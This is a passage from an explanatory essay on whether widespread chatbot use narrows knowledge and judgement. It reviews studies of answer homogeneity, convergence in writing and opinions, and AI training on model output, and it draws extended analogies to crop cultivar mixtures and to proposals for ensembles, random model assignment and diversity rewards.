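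Switching models therefore brought more variety than asking the same model again, but less than asking another person. Answers from different models were more alike than answers from different people in 12 of the 13 languages. The exception was Basque, in which people's answers were more alike.

A model's repeated answers tended to be more uniform, relative to people's answers, in languages it could translate into well. Better support for small languages could therefore make answers more uniform as well as more correct. However, some of the variety in weaker models' answers was worthless, because the smallest models sometimes wrote gibberish in languages other than English.

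The study had only about three human answers per prompt, and it didn't test the models behind the most popular chatbots. People's answers differ in style as well as ideas, and embeddings respond to both. The averages for different models and for different people are fairly close to the 0.70 to 0.72 that Schaeffer and colleagues found for answers with different ideas. The result is reasonable evidence that people write more varied answers than models do, but weak evidence that they know or mention more.

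### What models drop and what they promote

In *Narrowing the Horizon*, Peter, Simperl and Devlin identified which ideas had gone missing from models' answers, something a single diversity score can't show. They compared models before and after post-training, the stage at which developers teach a model to follow instructions and give answers that people like. They asked 64 versions of a question about the best way to tackle climate change, 50 times each, and sorted the solutions into 48 topics.

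Renewable energy gained the most. The odds that a large post-trained model would mention it were about 45 times those for a smaller model without post-training. If the smaller model mentioned it in 20% of answers, for example, 45 times the odds would mean that the large model mentioned it in about 92%, or 4.6 times as often.

Post-training made models less likely to mention social and political approaches, alternative economic systems and nuclear energy. Newer commercial models, including Claude Haiku and GPT-5-Nano, brought up nuclear energy and carbon pricing much more often than the other models, but hardly ever mentioned alternative economic systems. The change for nuclear energy suggests that an idea can disappear from one group of models and return in another, as long as developers still have text about it to train on.

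Questions about poverty and homelessness produced a similar pattern. Post-trained models were more likely to suggest worker retraining and a universal basic income, and less likely to suggest reforms affecting landlords or pensions.

Asking the newer models to brainstorm before answering reduced some of these tendencies, but alternative economic systems remained rare. ClimateGPT, a model trained specifically for climate questions, stayed closest to the pattern seen before post-training, though such systems were also rare in its answers.

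Peter, Simperl and Devlin see a bias towards technical solutions in the climate results. But they used many prompts that requested the "best" or "most promising" approach in a single sentence. A model that consistently gave one well-supported answer would therefore look narrow even if it could give all the others. Models before post-training are also an odd standard, because an idea that appears often in their answers isn't necessarily a good one.

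Libraries hold plenty of books about nuclear power and alternative economics, and a chatbot will discuss either topic if a user asks, so these neglected topics are also not minority knowledge in the strict sense. Someone who never thinks to ask about them may still read about them elsewhere, but is much less likely to come across the mountain method that way.

### A test for rare knowledge

According to the best available evidence, newer models give more varied information on well-documented topics than older ones, though less than a web search. There is less evidence about minority knowledge, and it is less encouraging. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of research on rare facts, reports that models' performance declines unevenly as facts become rarer. When models lack a rare fact, they often write something fluent but false instead of indicating uncertainty.

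This shows that models handle rare knowledge badly, not that they are getting worse at it. To find out whether they are, researchers would need to test successive models on the same pieces of knowledge. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) offers a useful starting point with its test of whether models can recall several verified accounts of a little-known fact without searching the web. It could detect a model that can still recall the dominant account of an event but no longer the others.

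To settle whether the range is narrowing, researchers could collect 1,000 practices and facts, without help from a model, from interviews, local archives and publications in languages with few speakers, and have people with local experience check them. They would then ask each new generation of models ordinary questions, followed by more specific ones, in English and in the local language. They would record whether the models mentioned each item unprompted, only when asked about it, or not at all. Items that moved from the first group to the second would no longer reach people who didn't know to ask about them, and items that moved to the third could no longer be found through the models.

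The study would need about 300 answers to each question to have a 95% chance of seeing a practice that appears in 1% of answers. Researchers would also need to know what people would find without a chatbot, because a practice that appears in 1% of answers may still reach more people than it did when the only description was a booklet in the district museum.

Finally, they would have to return to the district every few years to ask which methods people still know and use.

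## Whether people's writing and judgement are converging

Similar models harm a society's judgement only if people adopt their answers, so much of the dispute over monoculture depends on how much using a chatbot changes what people write and believe.

Even modest reliance can matter in a large group. Suppose 1,000 people estimate some quantity with independent errors, and each then blends in a chatbot's estimate, which is as accurate as one person's. Let w be the weight that each person gives the chatbot. Averaging removes most of people's own errors but none of the chatbot's, so the group's average is as reliable as the average of this many people who never asked the chatbot:

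**1 / (w² + (1 − w)²/1,000)**

| Weight on the chatbot | One person's typical error | Unaided people that the 1,000 are worth |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | Unchanged | 1,000 |
| 10% | 9% smaller | 93 |
| 25% | 21% smaller | 16 |
| 50% | 29% smaller | 4 |
| 100% | Unchanged | 1 |

Giving the chatbot some weight makes each person's estimate more accurate, but a weight of only 10% more than triples the typical error of the group's average. If the chatbot's typical error were half a person's, the lower figures would be up to four times as high. The calculation also makes groups without chatbots look more accurate than they are, because people who read the same newspapers already make some of the same mistakes.

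Most researchers have measured convergence in style or ideas rather than in factual beliefs. Style converges when two essays use the same polished phrases, even if they argue opposite cases. Ideas converge when two students each propose a car-free city centre in their own words. Factual beliefs converge when two chemists write down the same wrong boiling point, even if their notes look nothing alike. Only this third kind of convergence is a correlated error, and it is the hardest to study.

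### More alike in ideas

The best evidence on whether ideas are converging comes from experiments. In *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026), Alwin de Rooij and Michael Mose Biskjaer combined 61 measurements from 19 studies of people working with and without generative AI. Work done with AI was more alike by about a third of a standard deviation (d = 0.334), a small but statistically significant effect. If similarity scores follow normal curves, a random score from the AI group would be higher than a random score from the other group about 59% of the time, compared with 50% if AI made no difference. The result held when they varied the analysis, and a tendency to publish only positive findings did not explain it.

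An earlier version of the analysis, *Does generative AI make us think alike?* (de Rooij and Biskjaer, 2026), also found a stronger effect when people had a specific problem to solve. *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform* (Dolan, 2026) gives improving public transport as an example of such a problem, and listing creative uses for a paperclip as a more open task. Many everyday questions to chatbots are more like the transport problem.

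In an influential early experiment, *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) found that people's work can become more alike even as each person's work improves. They asked 293 people to write an eight-sentence story. Some worked alone, some could request one story idea from GPT-4, and others could request up to five. Another 600 people rated the stories without knowing that some writers had access to AI. Access to five ideas raised the ratings for novelty by 8.1% and for usefulness, which included the chance of finding a publisher, by 9.0%. The least creative writers gained the most.

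Doshi and Hauser also scored each story's similarity to the average of the others in its group, on a scale from 0 to 100. The score rose by 0.87 points when writers had access to one AI idea and by 0.72 points when they had access to five. These increases equal 10.7% and 8.9% of the 8.1-point range of scores among unaided stories. The stories also stayed close to the AI's suggestions. Extra ideas did little to restore variety, perhaps because they all came from the same model. Doshi and Hauser call this a social dilemma because each writer does better with AI while readers get a narrower choice. The firms in Kleinberg and Raghavan's hiring model are in a similar position.

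In *The Creative Link Between Words and Ideas is Weakening*, Moon, Kushlev and colleagues compared personal statements from 372,793 applicants to American universities, written before and after ChatGPT appeared. The vocabulary became more varied while the ideas became more alike, so someone looking only at wording could have concluded that diversity was growing. But the researchers could not control who used AI, and other things changed in the same years. For example, the US Supreme Court ended race-conscious admissions in 2023, which may have led many applicants to write about similar parts of their lives.

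The effect may also outlast the use of AI. *When ChatGPT is gone* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024), a study of 61 students, found that the creative benefit disappeared once students no longer had ChatGPT, but their answers were still more alike 30 days later. De Rooij and Biskjaer found signs of the same persistence, though few of their 19 studies tested for it. There is fairly strong evidence that AI makes ideas more alike in short creative tasks, but only suggestive evidence that it causes lasting changes in how people think.

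### More alike in style

Researchers can study style on a much larger scale because millions of texts are public. In *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (2025), Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues analysed more than 880,000 texts, including Reddit stories, news articles and academic papers. When language models polished human-written texts, the variance in writing complexity fell by 21–50% (11–29% in standard deviation). According to Scimex's *Chatbots are making our writing more similar* (2026), variability in published texts also dropped sharply when ChatGPT appeared, and greater use of LLMs was associated with further declines.

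The researchers conclude that polishing preserves the content. Nature Asia reports that in 87% of cases, the original and the rewritten text had a meaning-similarity score above 0.95. But such scores are weak evidence that nothing important changed, because Wright and colleagues found a score of 0.94 between a claim and its denial. The polishing models, such as GPT-3.5, are also old now.

The change extends beyond English. The Korean article *AI로 쓴 글은 왜 다 비슷할까* (Lee, 2026) cites a study by Juzek of news in 34 languages. Words that AI models favour became more common in 26 of them, with an average increase of 15.1%.

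When styles converge, one culture's style may become the standard. *AI是否正让文化和认知走向同质化* (刘, 2026), a Chinese newspaper's summary of a *Nature* feature, describes an experiment with Indian and American writers. AI autocomplete made writing more alike within each country and made the Indians' wording sound more American. Descriptions of Indian traditions such as Diwali became generic. This is closer to a loss of minority knowledge than a shared liking for certain adjectives is, because a generic account of Diwali omits details that an outsider could have learned.

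Some writers may still welcome the change. In their review of homogenization, Sourati and colleagues accept that a standard language can reduce prejudice against people who use non-standard dialects. An Indian applicant for a job in Chicago may want to sound American, just as a farmer may want to grow the variety that the local mill prefers.

### Scientific papers since ChatGPT

Scientists have strong reasons to use AI for writing, especially if English isn't their first language. The largest comparison in 刘's article covers more than 400,000 papers in the research database Web of Science. After ChatGPT's release, authors each published more papers, and the papers became more alike in content and style. But a before-and-after comparison can't separate ChatGPT's influence from other changes, such as researchers rushing into the same fashionable subjects.

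Some studies estimate which papers AI helped to write. Cong and Zhu (2025), in *Divergent LLM Adoption and Heterogeneous Convergence Paths in Research Writing*, did so for more than 627,000 papers and concluded that AI revision makes academic writing converge. Writing changed most among junior researchers and non-native English speakers. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) estimated that by September 2024, LLMs had modified 23.0% of sentences in computer science abstracts that closely resembled another abstract, compared with 18.7% in more distinctive ones. AI may have caused the resemblance, but researchers in crowded fields may also be more eager to use it to save time.

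Convergence in writing may be neither as steady nor as closely tied to AI as the other studies suggest. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) examined 44 years of papers from CHI, a conference on how people use computers, and counted the four-word phrases that appeared in at least two papers from the same year. These phrases averaged 0.39% of all four-word phrases from 2009 to 2020, rose to between 0.42% and 0.45% from 2021 to 2025, and returned to 0.39% in 2026. The rise began before ChatGPT existed and ended when AI use was probably at its highest, though shared phrases are only one aspect of style.

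A narrower choice of research subjects would matter more for knowledge than repeated phrases. UChicago Data Science's *New research shows how AI tools are expanding individual capabilities* describes a study of 41.3 million papers, which found that scientists who use AI publish about three times as many papers as other scientists, but that AI adoption was associated with a 4.63% fall in the range of topics studied. This fits Messeri and Crockett's prediction that AI tools would draw scientists towards the questions the tools handle best. The study is about AI as a research tool, though, and doesn't show that chatbots changed what scientists believe.

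### Resistance and new variety

People can notice a common style and avoid it. According to 刘, more and more writers leave out words and sentence patterns that sound like AI, so that readers don't mistake their work for a machine's. Briefly's *AI can 'same-ify' human expression* also mentions writers who have kept distinctive styles. Such resistance might help explain why shared phrasing at CHI fell in 2026, although newer models may also be less repetitive.

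The cognitive anthropologist Alberto Acerbi, whom 刘 quotes, argues that globalisation has reduced some broad measures of diversity, such as the number of languages, while new cultures have kept emerging on a smaller scale. His argument is a good reason to doubt that everyone will come to write and think in the same way.

However, both kinds of variety can return without solving the problems critics fear. A student who deletes every word that sounds like AI may keep the chatbot's argument and its factual mistakes. New slang among teenagers in the mountain district wouldn't bring back the old way of storing grain.

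### Opinions that move while people write

Writing with AI can also change what people think. Waldron (2023), in *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions*, describes an experiment by Maurice Jakesch, who asked more than 1,500 people to write a paragraph about whether social media is good for society. Some had an AI assistant biased for or against social media. They were twice as likely as people without it to write a paragraph that matched the assistant's bias, and more likely to report the same opinion afterwards.

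Sterling Williams-Ceci, Mor Naaman and colleagues tested more issues in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, published in *Science Advances* in March 2026. They ran two experiments with 2,582 people, using an autocomplete tool that favoured one side on subjects such as the death penalty. Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds* puts the effect at about 0.5 points on a 1-to-5 scale. Opinions moved even when people rejected the suggested text, and most people didn't notice the bias or the change in their own views. Warnings about possible bias made little difference.

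Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes* reports that the suggestions were also more persuasive than ready-written arguments. The researchers attribute this to people partly persuading themselves of a view as they write it out. 刘 reports that the influence on opinions was still detectable weeks later. An effect of that length could affect a vote, but whether it would last a year is unknown from this result.

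Opinions can shift by half a point on average without getting closer together. Suppose four people hold opinions at 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the assistant favours 5. If each moves up by half a point, the average rises from 2.5 to 3, but they disagree as much as before. If each instead moves a fifth of the way towards 5, the average also rises to 3, but the gap between the highest and lowest opinions shrinks from 3 points to 2.4. On a factual question, either change would be harmful if the assistant were wrong, because everyone's error would move in the same direction.

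These experiments are strong evidence that a biased assistant can move opinions, but weaker evidence about ordinary chatbots, because the researchers introduced the bias on purpose. The death penalty is also partly a question of values, so someone who changes their mind about it hasn't clearly made a mistake.

### Tasks with a right answer

People also copy AI mistakes when there is a correct answer. In an experiment in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, participants looked at 12 faces and decided whether they were mostly happy or mostly sad. They then saw a biased AI algorithm's answer and could change their own. They changed it on about 33% of the trials where the algorithm disagreed with them, but on only 0.3% of those where it agreed. Using the algorithm also made their own judgements more biased.

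*Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* tested whether such errors continue without the AI. Participants classified images in a simulated medical diagnosis with help from a fictitious AI system that made systematic mistakes. When they later worked alone, they made the same kind of mistake. But in both experiments, everyone saw the AI's answer and had little other information. In everyday life, people choose when to ask a chatbot and can check with someone else.

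Spiro looked for a similar influence among people who had that choice. The study used 179 Metaculus questions that were open before and after ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022. For each, Spiro compared the crowd's last forecast before 1 November with its first after 1 February 2023. Forecasts tended to move towards those of the three models, with a correlation of 0.20.

But forecasters and models could both get closer to the truth without any contact between them, since news about an event accumulates as it approaches. Spiro allowed for this with the equation

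**change = a + b × (outcome − old forecast) + w × (model's forecast − old forecast)**

Here a is a constant, b measures movement towards the truth, and w measures any additional movement towards the models. The estimate of w was 0.023, so the crowd moved about 2% of the way to the models' forecasts. The 95% confidence interval ran from −0.027 to 0.073, so the apparent movement towards them was no longer statistically significant.

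This null result is only weak evidence against an effect, because a study of this size would detect a true effect as large as the estimate only 23% of the time. Spiro suggests that about 500 questions would raise that chance to 80%, but the study's standard error implies that about 1,300 would be needed. The standard error would have to shrink from 0.025 to about 0.009, a factor of 2.7, which takes about 2.7² times as many questions.

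The interval also includes effects large enough to matter. If w is treated as the average weight on a chatbot in the earlier calculation, a value of 0.073 would make a crowd of 1,000 worth only about 160 unaided people.

Metaculus forecasters are also unusually skilled. The Brier score is the average squared gap between a forecast and what happened, so lower is better, and always answering 50% would score 0.25. The forecasters scored 0.084, compared with 0.161 for the best model. People who forecast that well have little reason to copy a chatbot. The crowd forecast is also a median, which may barely move if only a few people change their forecasts.

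The timing is an even bigger limitation. The later forecasts date from about two months after ChatGPT appeared, when few people could have formed a habit of consulting it. Spiro collected the AI forecasts in 2025, from models that did not exist in early 2023, so nobody forecasting then could have copied them. Even a precise estimate of zero would therefore reveal little about how people use chatbots in 2026.

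Spiro's third study compared people's and models' biases by subject. Before ChatGPT, the two had very similar biases across five subject areas, with a correlation of 0.87. Afterwards, the correlation was −0.28. On technology questions, for example, forecasters had overestimated the chance of "yes" by 25 percentage points, as the models did, but later underestimated it by 8. Forecasters may have learned to correct for the models' errors, or the change may be due to chance. The later period had only 60 questions, eight of them about technology, and the change wasn't statistically significant.

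Spiro draws a different warning from the early resemblance. If models have learned people's existing biases, a chatbot may confirm a mistake that a colleague with another view would have challenged. That is plausible, but neither study tested it. There is good laboratory evidence that people can absorb an AI system's factual errors, but almost none about how often this leads much of the public to believe the same false thing.

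### A trial of shared mistakes

A randomised trial, which Spiro also recommends, could supply that evidence. Researchers would first collect several hundred practical questions with verified answers. These would include some that all the leading chatbots get right, some that only one gets wrong, and some that all the chatbots answer with the same mistake.

They would then recruit ordinary people and randomly assign them to three groups for six months. Everyone in the single-chatbot group would use the same service. Each member of the mixed group would use one of several services, and the researchers would pay the comparison group not to use any. Each month, participants would research a few of the questions by any means their group allowed, and a month later they would answer the same questions from memory.

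The researchers would measure accuracy, how often two people in the same group gave the same wrong answer, and how far each group's average was from the truth on questions with numerical answers. If shared mistakes were more common in the single-chatbot group than in the mixed group, using a wider range of chatbots would help. If they were equally common in both but rarer in the comparison group, errors the models share would be reaching people whichever service they used.

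If 10% of people without chatbots hold a particular false belief, the trial would need about 700 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 15%. The researchers would have to leave out questions where a mistake could injure someone, such as drug doses, and tell everyone the correct answers at the end.

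## Mixing varieties and mixing models

Farm researchers have compared fields of a single cultivar with fields that contain several. Mixing cultivars usually helps, but how much it helps varies greatly. The reasons for that variation suggest which kinds of diversity could help people who use AI.

### How a mixed field slows disease

A fungal spore has to land on another susceptible plant to spread the disease. *Cultivar Mixtures* (Castro, 2001) gives several reasons why this happens less often in a mixed field. Susceptible plants stand farther apart, so more spores miss them, and the resistant plants in between catch some spores. A spore that lands on a plant it can't infect may also trigger that plant's defences, which partly protect it against strains that could otherwise infect it. When two or more strains are active, these triggered defences may account for 20–40% of the reduction in disease.

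Small reductions add up because a disease can go through many generations in one season. In the simplest case, a share m of the plants are susceptible and the rest are immune. After n generations, the amount of disease on the susceptible plants, as a fraction of what it would be in a fully susceptible field, is

**mⁿ**

If half the plants in a mixture are susceptible, it should in theory have 50% as much disease as a fully susceptible field after one generation of spores, and about 3% as much after five. Real mixtures do less well, partly because many spores land close to where they started. In trials that Castro compiled, mixtures reduced stripe rust, a wheat disease, by 14–64%. In one set of trials, the average reduction was 31% with two varieties, 42% with three and 49% with four, but adding a fifth did not reduce the disease further.

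Mixing varieties works best against diseases that travel on the wind, reproduce quickly and attack only certain varieties. It does little against a disease that can infect every variety in the field. Mixing also works better for small plants such as wheat than for large ones such as apple trees, because many spores from a large plant land back on the same plant.

### Alternating rows in Yunnan

The best-known trials took place in Yunnan, in south-west China, where a fungal disease called rice blast caused heavy losses. Farmers there grew fairly resistant hybrid rice and smaller amounts of glutinous (sticky) rice, which was highly susceptible but sold for about twice the price. Zhu Youyong and colleagues published their main results in *Nature* in 2000 and also describe the project in *Exploiting Biodiversity for Sustainable Pest Management* (Mew, Borromeo and Hardy, 2001).

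In their first experiment, in 1997, they planted different varieties in neighbouring plots, but this did not protect the plots where every plant was susceptible, and blast was still severe there. Farmers elsewhere in the county changed the design, planting one row of glutinous rice after every four rows of hybrid, similar to what a few of them had done since the 1980s. This time there was much less disease.

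In 1998, farmers planted such mixtures in all the rice fields of five townships, covering 812 hectares. The trial grew to 3,342 hectares in 1999. At each survey site, the researchers divided one field into three plots, with the mixture in one and each variety alone in the others. Blast on the glutinous rice was at least 94% less severe in the 1998 mixtures than in the single-variety plots. Blast on the hybrids was also less severe in the mixtures, by 1–25% in 1998 and by an average of 59% in 1999. According to Rice Today, the magazine of the International Rice Research Institute, mixing raised the yield of the glutinous rice by 89%.

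Mixed fields produced 826–917 kg more rice per hectare than fields of hybrid rice alone, a gain of roughly 10%. Some of the gain came from growing more plants, because the researchers kept the hybrid rows at their usual spacing and added glutinous rows between them. The glutinous plants were also 35–40 cm taller than the hybrids, which helped them stay dry. Castro cites later measurements in which mixing cut the share of the glutinous plants' leaf area covered by dew from 84% to 36%. Two varieties of the same height would probably not have had this advantage.

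### Smaller gains elsewhere

Most mixtures bring much smaller gains. A European Commission summary of a review of 32 papers on wheat reports an average yield increase of 3.5%, or 6.2% where disease was severe. Another Commission summary, covering 91 papers on various crops other than rice, reports an average increase of 2.2% and steadier yields from year to year. *Increased yield stability of field-grown winter barley (Hordeum vulgare L.) varietal mixtures* describes an experiment in which mixing made yields steadier without raising the average.

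These reviews compare a mixture with the average of its varieties, not with the best of them. If one wheat variety yields 10 tonnes per hectare and another yields 9, a mixture that beats their average by 3.5% yields about 9.8 tonnes. A farmer who knew which variety would do best would therefore harvest slightly more by planting it alone, so a mixture is more useful when nobody can predict the best variety.

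A poorly chosen mixture can substantially reduce yields. In *Mix and manage*, a three-year study of wheat blast, mixing raised yields by an average of 2% without fungicide, but individual results ranged from a 27% gain to a 24% loss. Both extremes came from the same two varieties, in different proportions and years. A pathogen may also evolve a strain that can infect every variety in the mixture. Castro considers this a real possibility but notes that such strains may spread more slowly than specialised ones. The plant pathologist Christopher Mundt writes in Mew and colleagues' book that, in limited field observations, mixtures had not rapidly favoured strains that can infect every variety.

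Most growers still plant single varieties, although mixtures have become popular in a few countries. Enjalbert, Gawinowski and colleagues (2025), in *Mélanges de variétés de blé*, estimate that mixtures made up 18.5% of French soft wheat in 2024 and about 40% of wheat in Denmark. French farmers who used mixtures mainly wanted easier management and less risk. The researchers add that nobody has shown that mixtures reduce pesticide use.

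Many of the obstacles to mixing varieties are commercial. Irish Farmers Journal's *Mixing varieties to reduce disease and fungicide use* explains that seed companies have little time between harvest and autumn planting to blend large volumes, and that big mills want grain that behaves consistently. Louwaars's *Puritans and Blenders* describes a seed trade that has learned to keep its varieties pure and worries about merchants mixing them with other companies' seed. In Britain, AHDB's *New project seeds wheat variety blend use in the UK* announces trials from 2025 to 2029 that include milling and baking tests, partly to persuade millers.

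Growers who want to mix varieties also need to know which ones have different resistances. *Optimizing Clubroot Management and the Role of Canola Cultivar Mixtures* warns that this information may be proprietary or may not exist. Buyers of AI have the same problem, because companies seldom publish their training data.

### What has to differ

Mixing helps only if the components have different vulnerabilities. Planting ten maize hybrids together would have given little protection in 1970 if they all had the Texas cytoplasm. Similarly, consulting ten chatbots that have learned the same mistake is no better than consulting one. In the European Commission's wheat summary, mixtures gained an extra 2.9% when their varieties differed in resistance to a disease that was seriously affecting the field.

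Leading models from different companies still share many errors, so adding another popular chatbot may not add useful diversity. The benefit of mixing crop varieties also compounds over repeated rounds of infection, as the formula mⁿ shows, whereas most chatbot errors reach users directly, so n is effectively 1. Diversity could have a larger effect when models learn from one another's output over many rounds.

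### Splitting the same text among 16 models

Hodel and West tested this with small language models. They took identical copies of a model already trained on general text and trained them further on Wikipedia articles. They compared groups of 1, 2, 4 and 16 models. Each group received about 800,000 tokens (words or parts of words) in total, divided equally and at random among its models, so each model in the group of 16 learned from about 50,000 tokens.

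Each model then wrote continuations of Wikipedia passages. The researchers pooled and shuffled the continuations, divided them equally among the models, and trained each model on its share. They ran ten rounds of this, testing the models each round on the same unseen Wikipedia text.

They measured performance by perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts the text better. A model with a perplexity of 20 predicts about as well as one choosing among 20 equally likely tokens each time. A group's score was the average over its members.

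The single model did best at first because it had the most original text to learn from, but it got worse quickly. The group of 16 started badly and improved. Averaged over all ten rounds, the group of four did best. This held for both OPT-125m and GPT-2, which each have about 125 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). When Hodel and West extended the OPT experiment to 20 rounds, the best group size continued to rise.

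Their explanation is that a model learns little from its own output and repeats its mistakes, while text from a different model can contain something useful. They tested several simpler explanations, including overfitting (learning the training text too closely), and found that none accounted for the results by itself.

They also varied the experiment to make it more realistic:

| Change | Result |
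| --- | --- |
| A larger model with 350 million parameters | The best group over ten rounds had 16 models instead of four |
| 10% original text in every round | All groups generally improved, the single model most, but diversity still helped in later rounds |
| More randomness in the models' writing | A moderate amount helped the single model slightly, while a large amount badly harmed the diverse groups |
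| One OPT model paired with one GPT-2 model | The mixed pair did better than two models of the same kind |
| Two models trained on different text | They did better than two models trained on the same text |

In the last two experiments, diversity had no initial disadvantage, because adding a model did not reduce the text available to the others. Adding similar models did not prevent the decline, so the benefit came from differences between the models, as it does with crop varieties.

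Commercial systems are very different from these experiments. Hodel and West estimate that leading models have trillions of parameters and about a million times as much training text. Developers can also keep their old human-written text, and doing so protected rare words completely in Le's experiment with Darwin's book. The variation with 10% original text came closer to this but still discarded most of the human text after the first round.

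A better perplexity score also doesn't show that rare knowledge survived. Most of the score depends on ordinary words and grammar, so a model could improve while losing its only description of a mountain storage method. In every group, the spread of scores across passages narrowed over the ten rounds, which suggests that diversity slowed the loss of variety without stopping it. The experiment is good evidence that using different models can reduce the harm from training on their own output, but it can't show how many companies there should be, especially if they all train on the same web pages.

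### Asking several models, or combining them

The simplest proposal is for people to consult more than one chatbot. Suppose two chatbots each get 10 of 100 questions wrong. They both miss five of the same questions, and on three of those they give the same wrong answer. A user who asks both will see them disagree on 12 questions. If the user settles all 12 correctly, only three errors remain.

Asking a second chatbot requires 100 extra queries and 12 investigations, and perhaps a second subscription. That may be worthwhile for a medical question but not for a film recommendation. The second chatbot mainly reduces shared errors. It could also reveal an omission, but only if it mentions what the first left out.

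A company can compare models for its users by combining several in an ensemble. Running five similar models takes about five times as much computing as running one, and the company must absorb the extra cost or raise prices. The hiring simulation by Hedden and Raghavan showed that an ensemble can make better decisions than separate models. But if everyone uses the same ensemble, its remaining mistakes affect everyone.

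Combining models can also make omissions more common. Suppose three independent models each mention the mountain method in 10% of their answers. If the combined answer includes only methods that at least two models mention, the mountain method appears in 2.8% of combined answers. If it includes every method that any model mentions, the mountain method appears in 27.1%. The longer list would also contain more mistakes, so a company has to choose between filtering out errors and keeping rare knowledge. It could require agreement between models for boiling points and list every suggestion for farming methods, though many questions involve both facts and alternatives.

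### Assigning models at random

A service could send each question to one model at random instead of combining models. Creel and Hellman proposed this for hiring, so that a mistake in one algorithm would not shut the same person out everywhere. In a later manuscript, which Hedden and Raghavan discuss, Creel argues that people shut out by a shared algorithm could reasonably object to it if a cheap alternative would leave fewer people in their position. Hedden and Raghavan reply that passing an automated screening is usually worth little to someone who still doesn't get the job.

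That reply doesn't apply to chatbots, since a user who gets a correct answer benefits immediately. Suppose five equally accurate models are each wrong on 10% of questions, independently of one another. If everyone uses the same model, there is a 10% chance that everyone gets a wrong answer to an urgent question. If the service divides users evenly among the five, the chance that most of them get a wrong answer is about 0.9%. The average number of wrong answers stays the same, but they are less likely to affect most users at once. Users who compare answers may also notice that they differ.

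Random assignment can help with omissions too. If one of the five models describes the mountain method, a fifth of the people who ask will hear about it, whereas none would under a majority vote.

Assigning models to users at random can leave some with a weaker one. If one model is right 95% of the time and another 90%, an even split gives users a correct answer 92.5% of the time. Someone asking about a drug dose could fairly object to getting the worse model for the sake of diversity. Random assignment is easier to defend when the models are about equally good, and it achieves little if they make the same mistakes.

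### Models that learn from different text

Specialised models could supply knowledge that general ones lack. Hodel and West suggest subsidies for systems that use less common training data, serve minority communities and produce different output from mainstream models. In one of their experiments, two models trained and tested on separate collections of text did better from the start than a single model trained and tested on both. A model for the mountain district might likewise answer local questions better, even if it did worse on a general test.

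Someone has to pay to collect the text, check it and maintain the model. A model for a small community probably wouldn't attract enough customers to cover this, so taxpayers or charities would have to fund it, or volunteers would have to do the work. The model would mainly address the loss of minority knowledge, and only if people in the district used it. Hodel and West pooled the models' text in every round, but outsiders would learn nothing from a chatbot that only local people used unless its output also reached them.

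National models offer a similar benefit on a larger scale. In 2025 Swiss public institutions released Apertus, a model trained on text in more than 1,000 languages. Such a model can be trained on sources that a commercial developer has little reason to collect, and it gives a country an alternative if a foreign company withdraws its service. But a national model can favour the country's majority over its minorities, and a government may require it to avoid certain subjects.

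Models with different names can share the same knowledge and errors. AI Singapore trained its first SEA-LION models for South-East Asian languages from scratch, but built later versions on models from companies such as Meta and Google. Adapting an existing model is much cheaper and often gives better answers, but it may also carry over the original's weaknesses, much as many different hybrids inherited the Texas cytoplasm. A government that wants independence from foreign models therefore has to consider what its model was built from, as well as who owns it.

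### Rewarding varied answers

Developers can also try to get more variety from a single model. A model might give the textbook storage method in nine answers out of ten and the mountain method in the tenth. Ordinary training would not push it to change that ratio if every correct answer earned one point. A different reward could split one point among answers with the same content. Each textbook answer would then earn a ninth of a point and the mountain answer a full point, so training would make the mountain method more common until the two were about equal.

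Invented methods are also rare, so the reward must exclude wrong answers. Ordinary raters may not know the mountain method, so the developer would have to pay experts to identify answers that are unusual but correct. Users might also find the answers longer or less decisive. The approach could bring neglected knowledge back into use, but only if the model already has some information about it. It wouldn't fix shared factual errors, because a question such as a chemical's boiling point needs one correct answer rather than a range of answers.

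Prompting is cheaper, and tests by Schaeffer and colleagues showed that it can make a model's most common idea less dominant. But giving models a reason to differ may not be enough. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026) cites an experiment by Ballestero and colleagues in which people gave more varied answers when a game rewarded them for differing, while language models' answers stayed as similar as before. A developer would need to check that a prompt or a new reward changes what the model tells people.

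### Private costs and shared benefits

Suppose a million people use a chatbot that is right 95% of the time, and one of them switches to a different model that is right 93% of the time. That person's errors rise from five to seven per 100 questions, while the number of people exposed to the first chatbot's mistakes falls by only one. Even someone who cares about diversity has little reason to switch alone.

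*Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (2026) analyses a similar problem for writers who decide how closely to follow a common AI style. Let b be a writer's benefit from conforming, θ the value the writer puts on being distinctive, and c a cost that limits how far the writer conforms. If b is greater than θ, the writer's best level of conformity is

**(b − θ) / (b − θ + c)**

Other writers also benefit from the contrast with this writer's style. The best level of conformity for the group is found by subtracting the value of that contrast from b − θ in both places it appears. If b is 4, θ is 1 and c is 3, the writer conforms by 50%. If the contrast is worth 2 to others, the best level for the group is 25%. The two levels differ because each writer ignores the benefit to others, even though no one has made a mistake.

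AI companies face similar incentives. A company that trains on obscure text pays the whole cost of collecting it, while most customers compare models on common tasks. If its model helps the public catch a rival's mistakes, the company can't charge for that. In some markets, crowding gives people a reason to choose differently. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* simulates AI agents in a freight market where prices, capacities and ratings respond to their choices. The agents agreed strongly on the first day, but whether this lasted depended on the market's rules. A popular lorry company can run out of space, which sends customers elsewhere. Chatbot users don't have this reason to switch, because a chatbot can give the same answer to a million people.

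Diversity spreads more easily when adopting it is also profitable. In a survey in Mew and colleagues' book, Yunnan farmers who grew the rice mixture spent $10.50 per hectare on pesticides in 1999, compared with $42.92 for those who didn't, and earned about $320 more per hectare after cash costs. The farmers who adopted it may have differed in other ways, but they also earned $162 more than they had in 1996. By 2000 the mixture covered 42,500 hectares, helped by government training. An AI service might spread in the same way if it could show that using a second model led to fewer costly mistakes.

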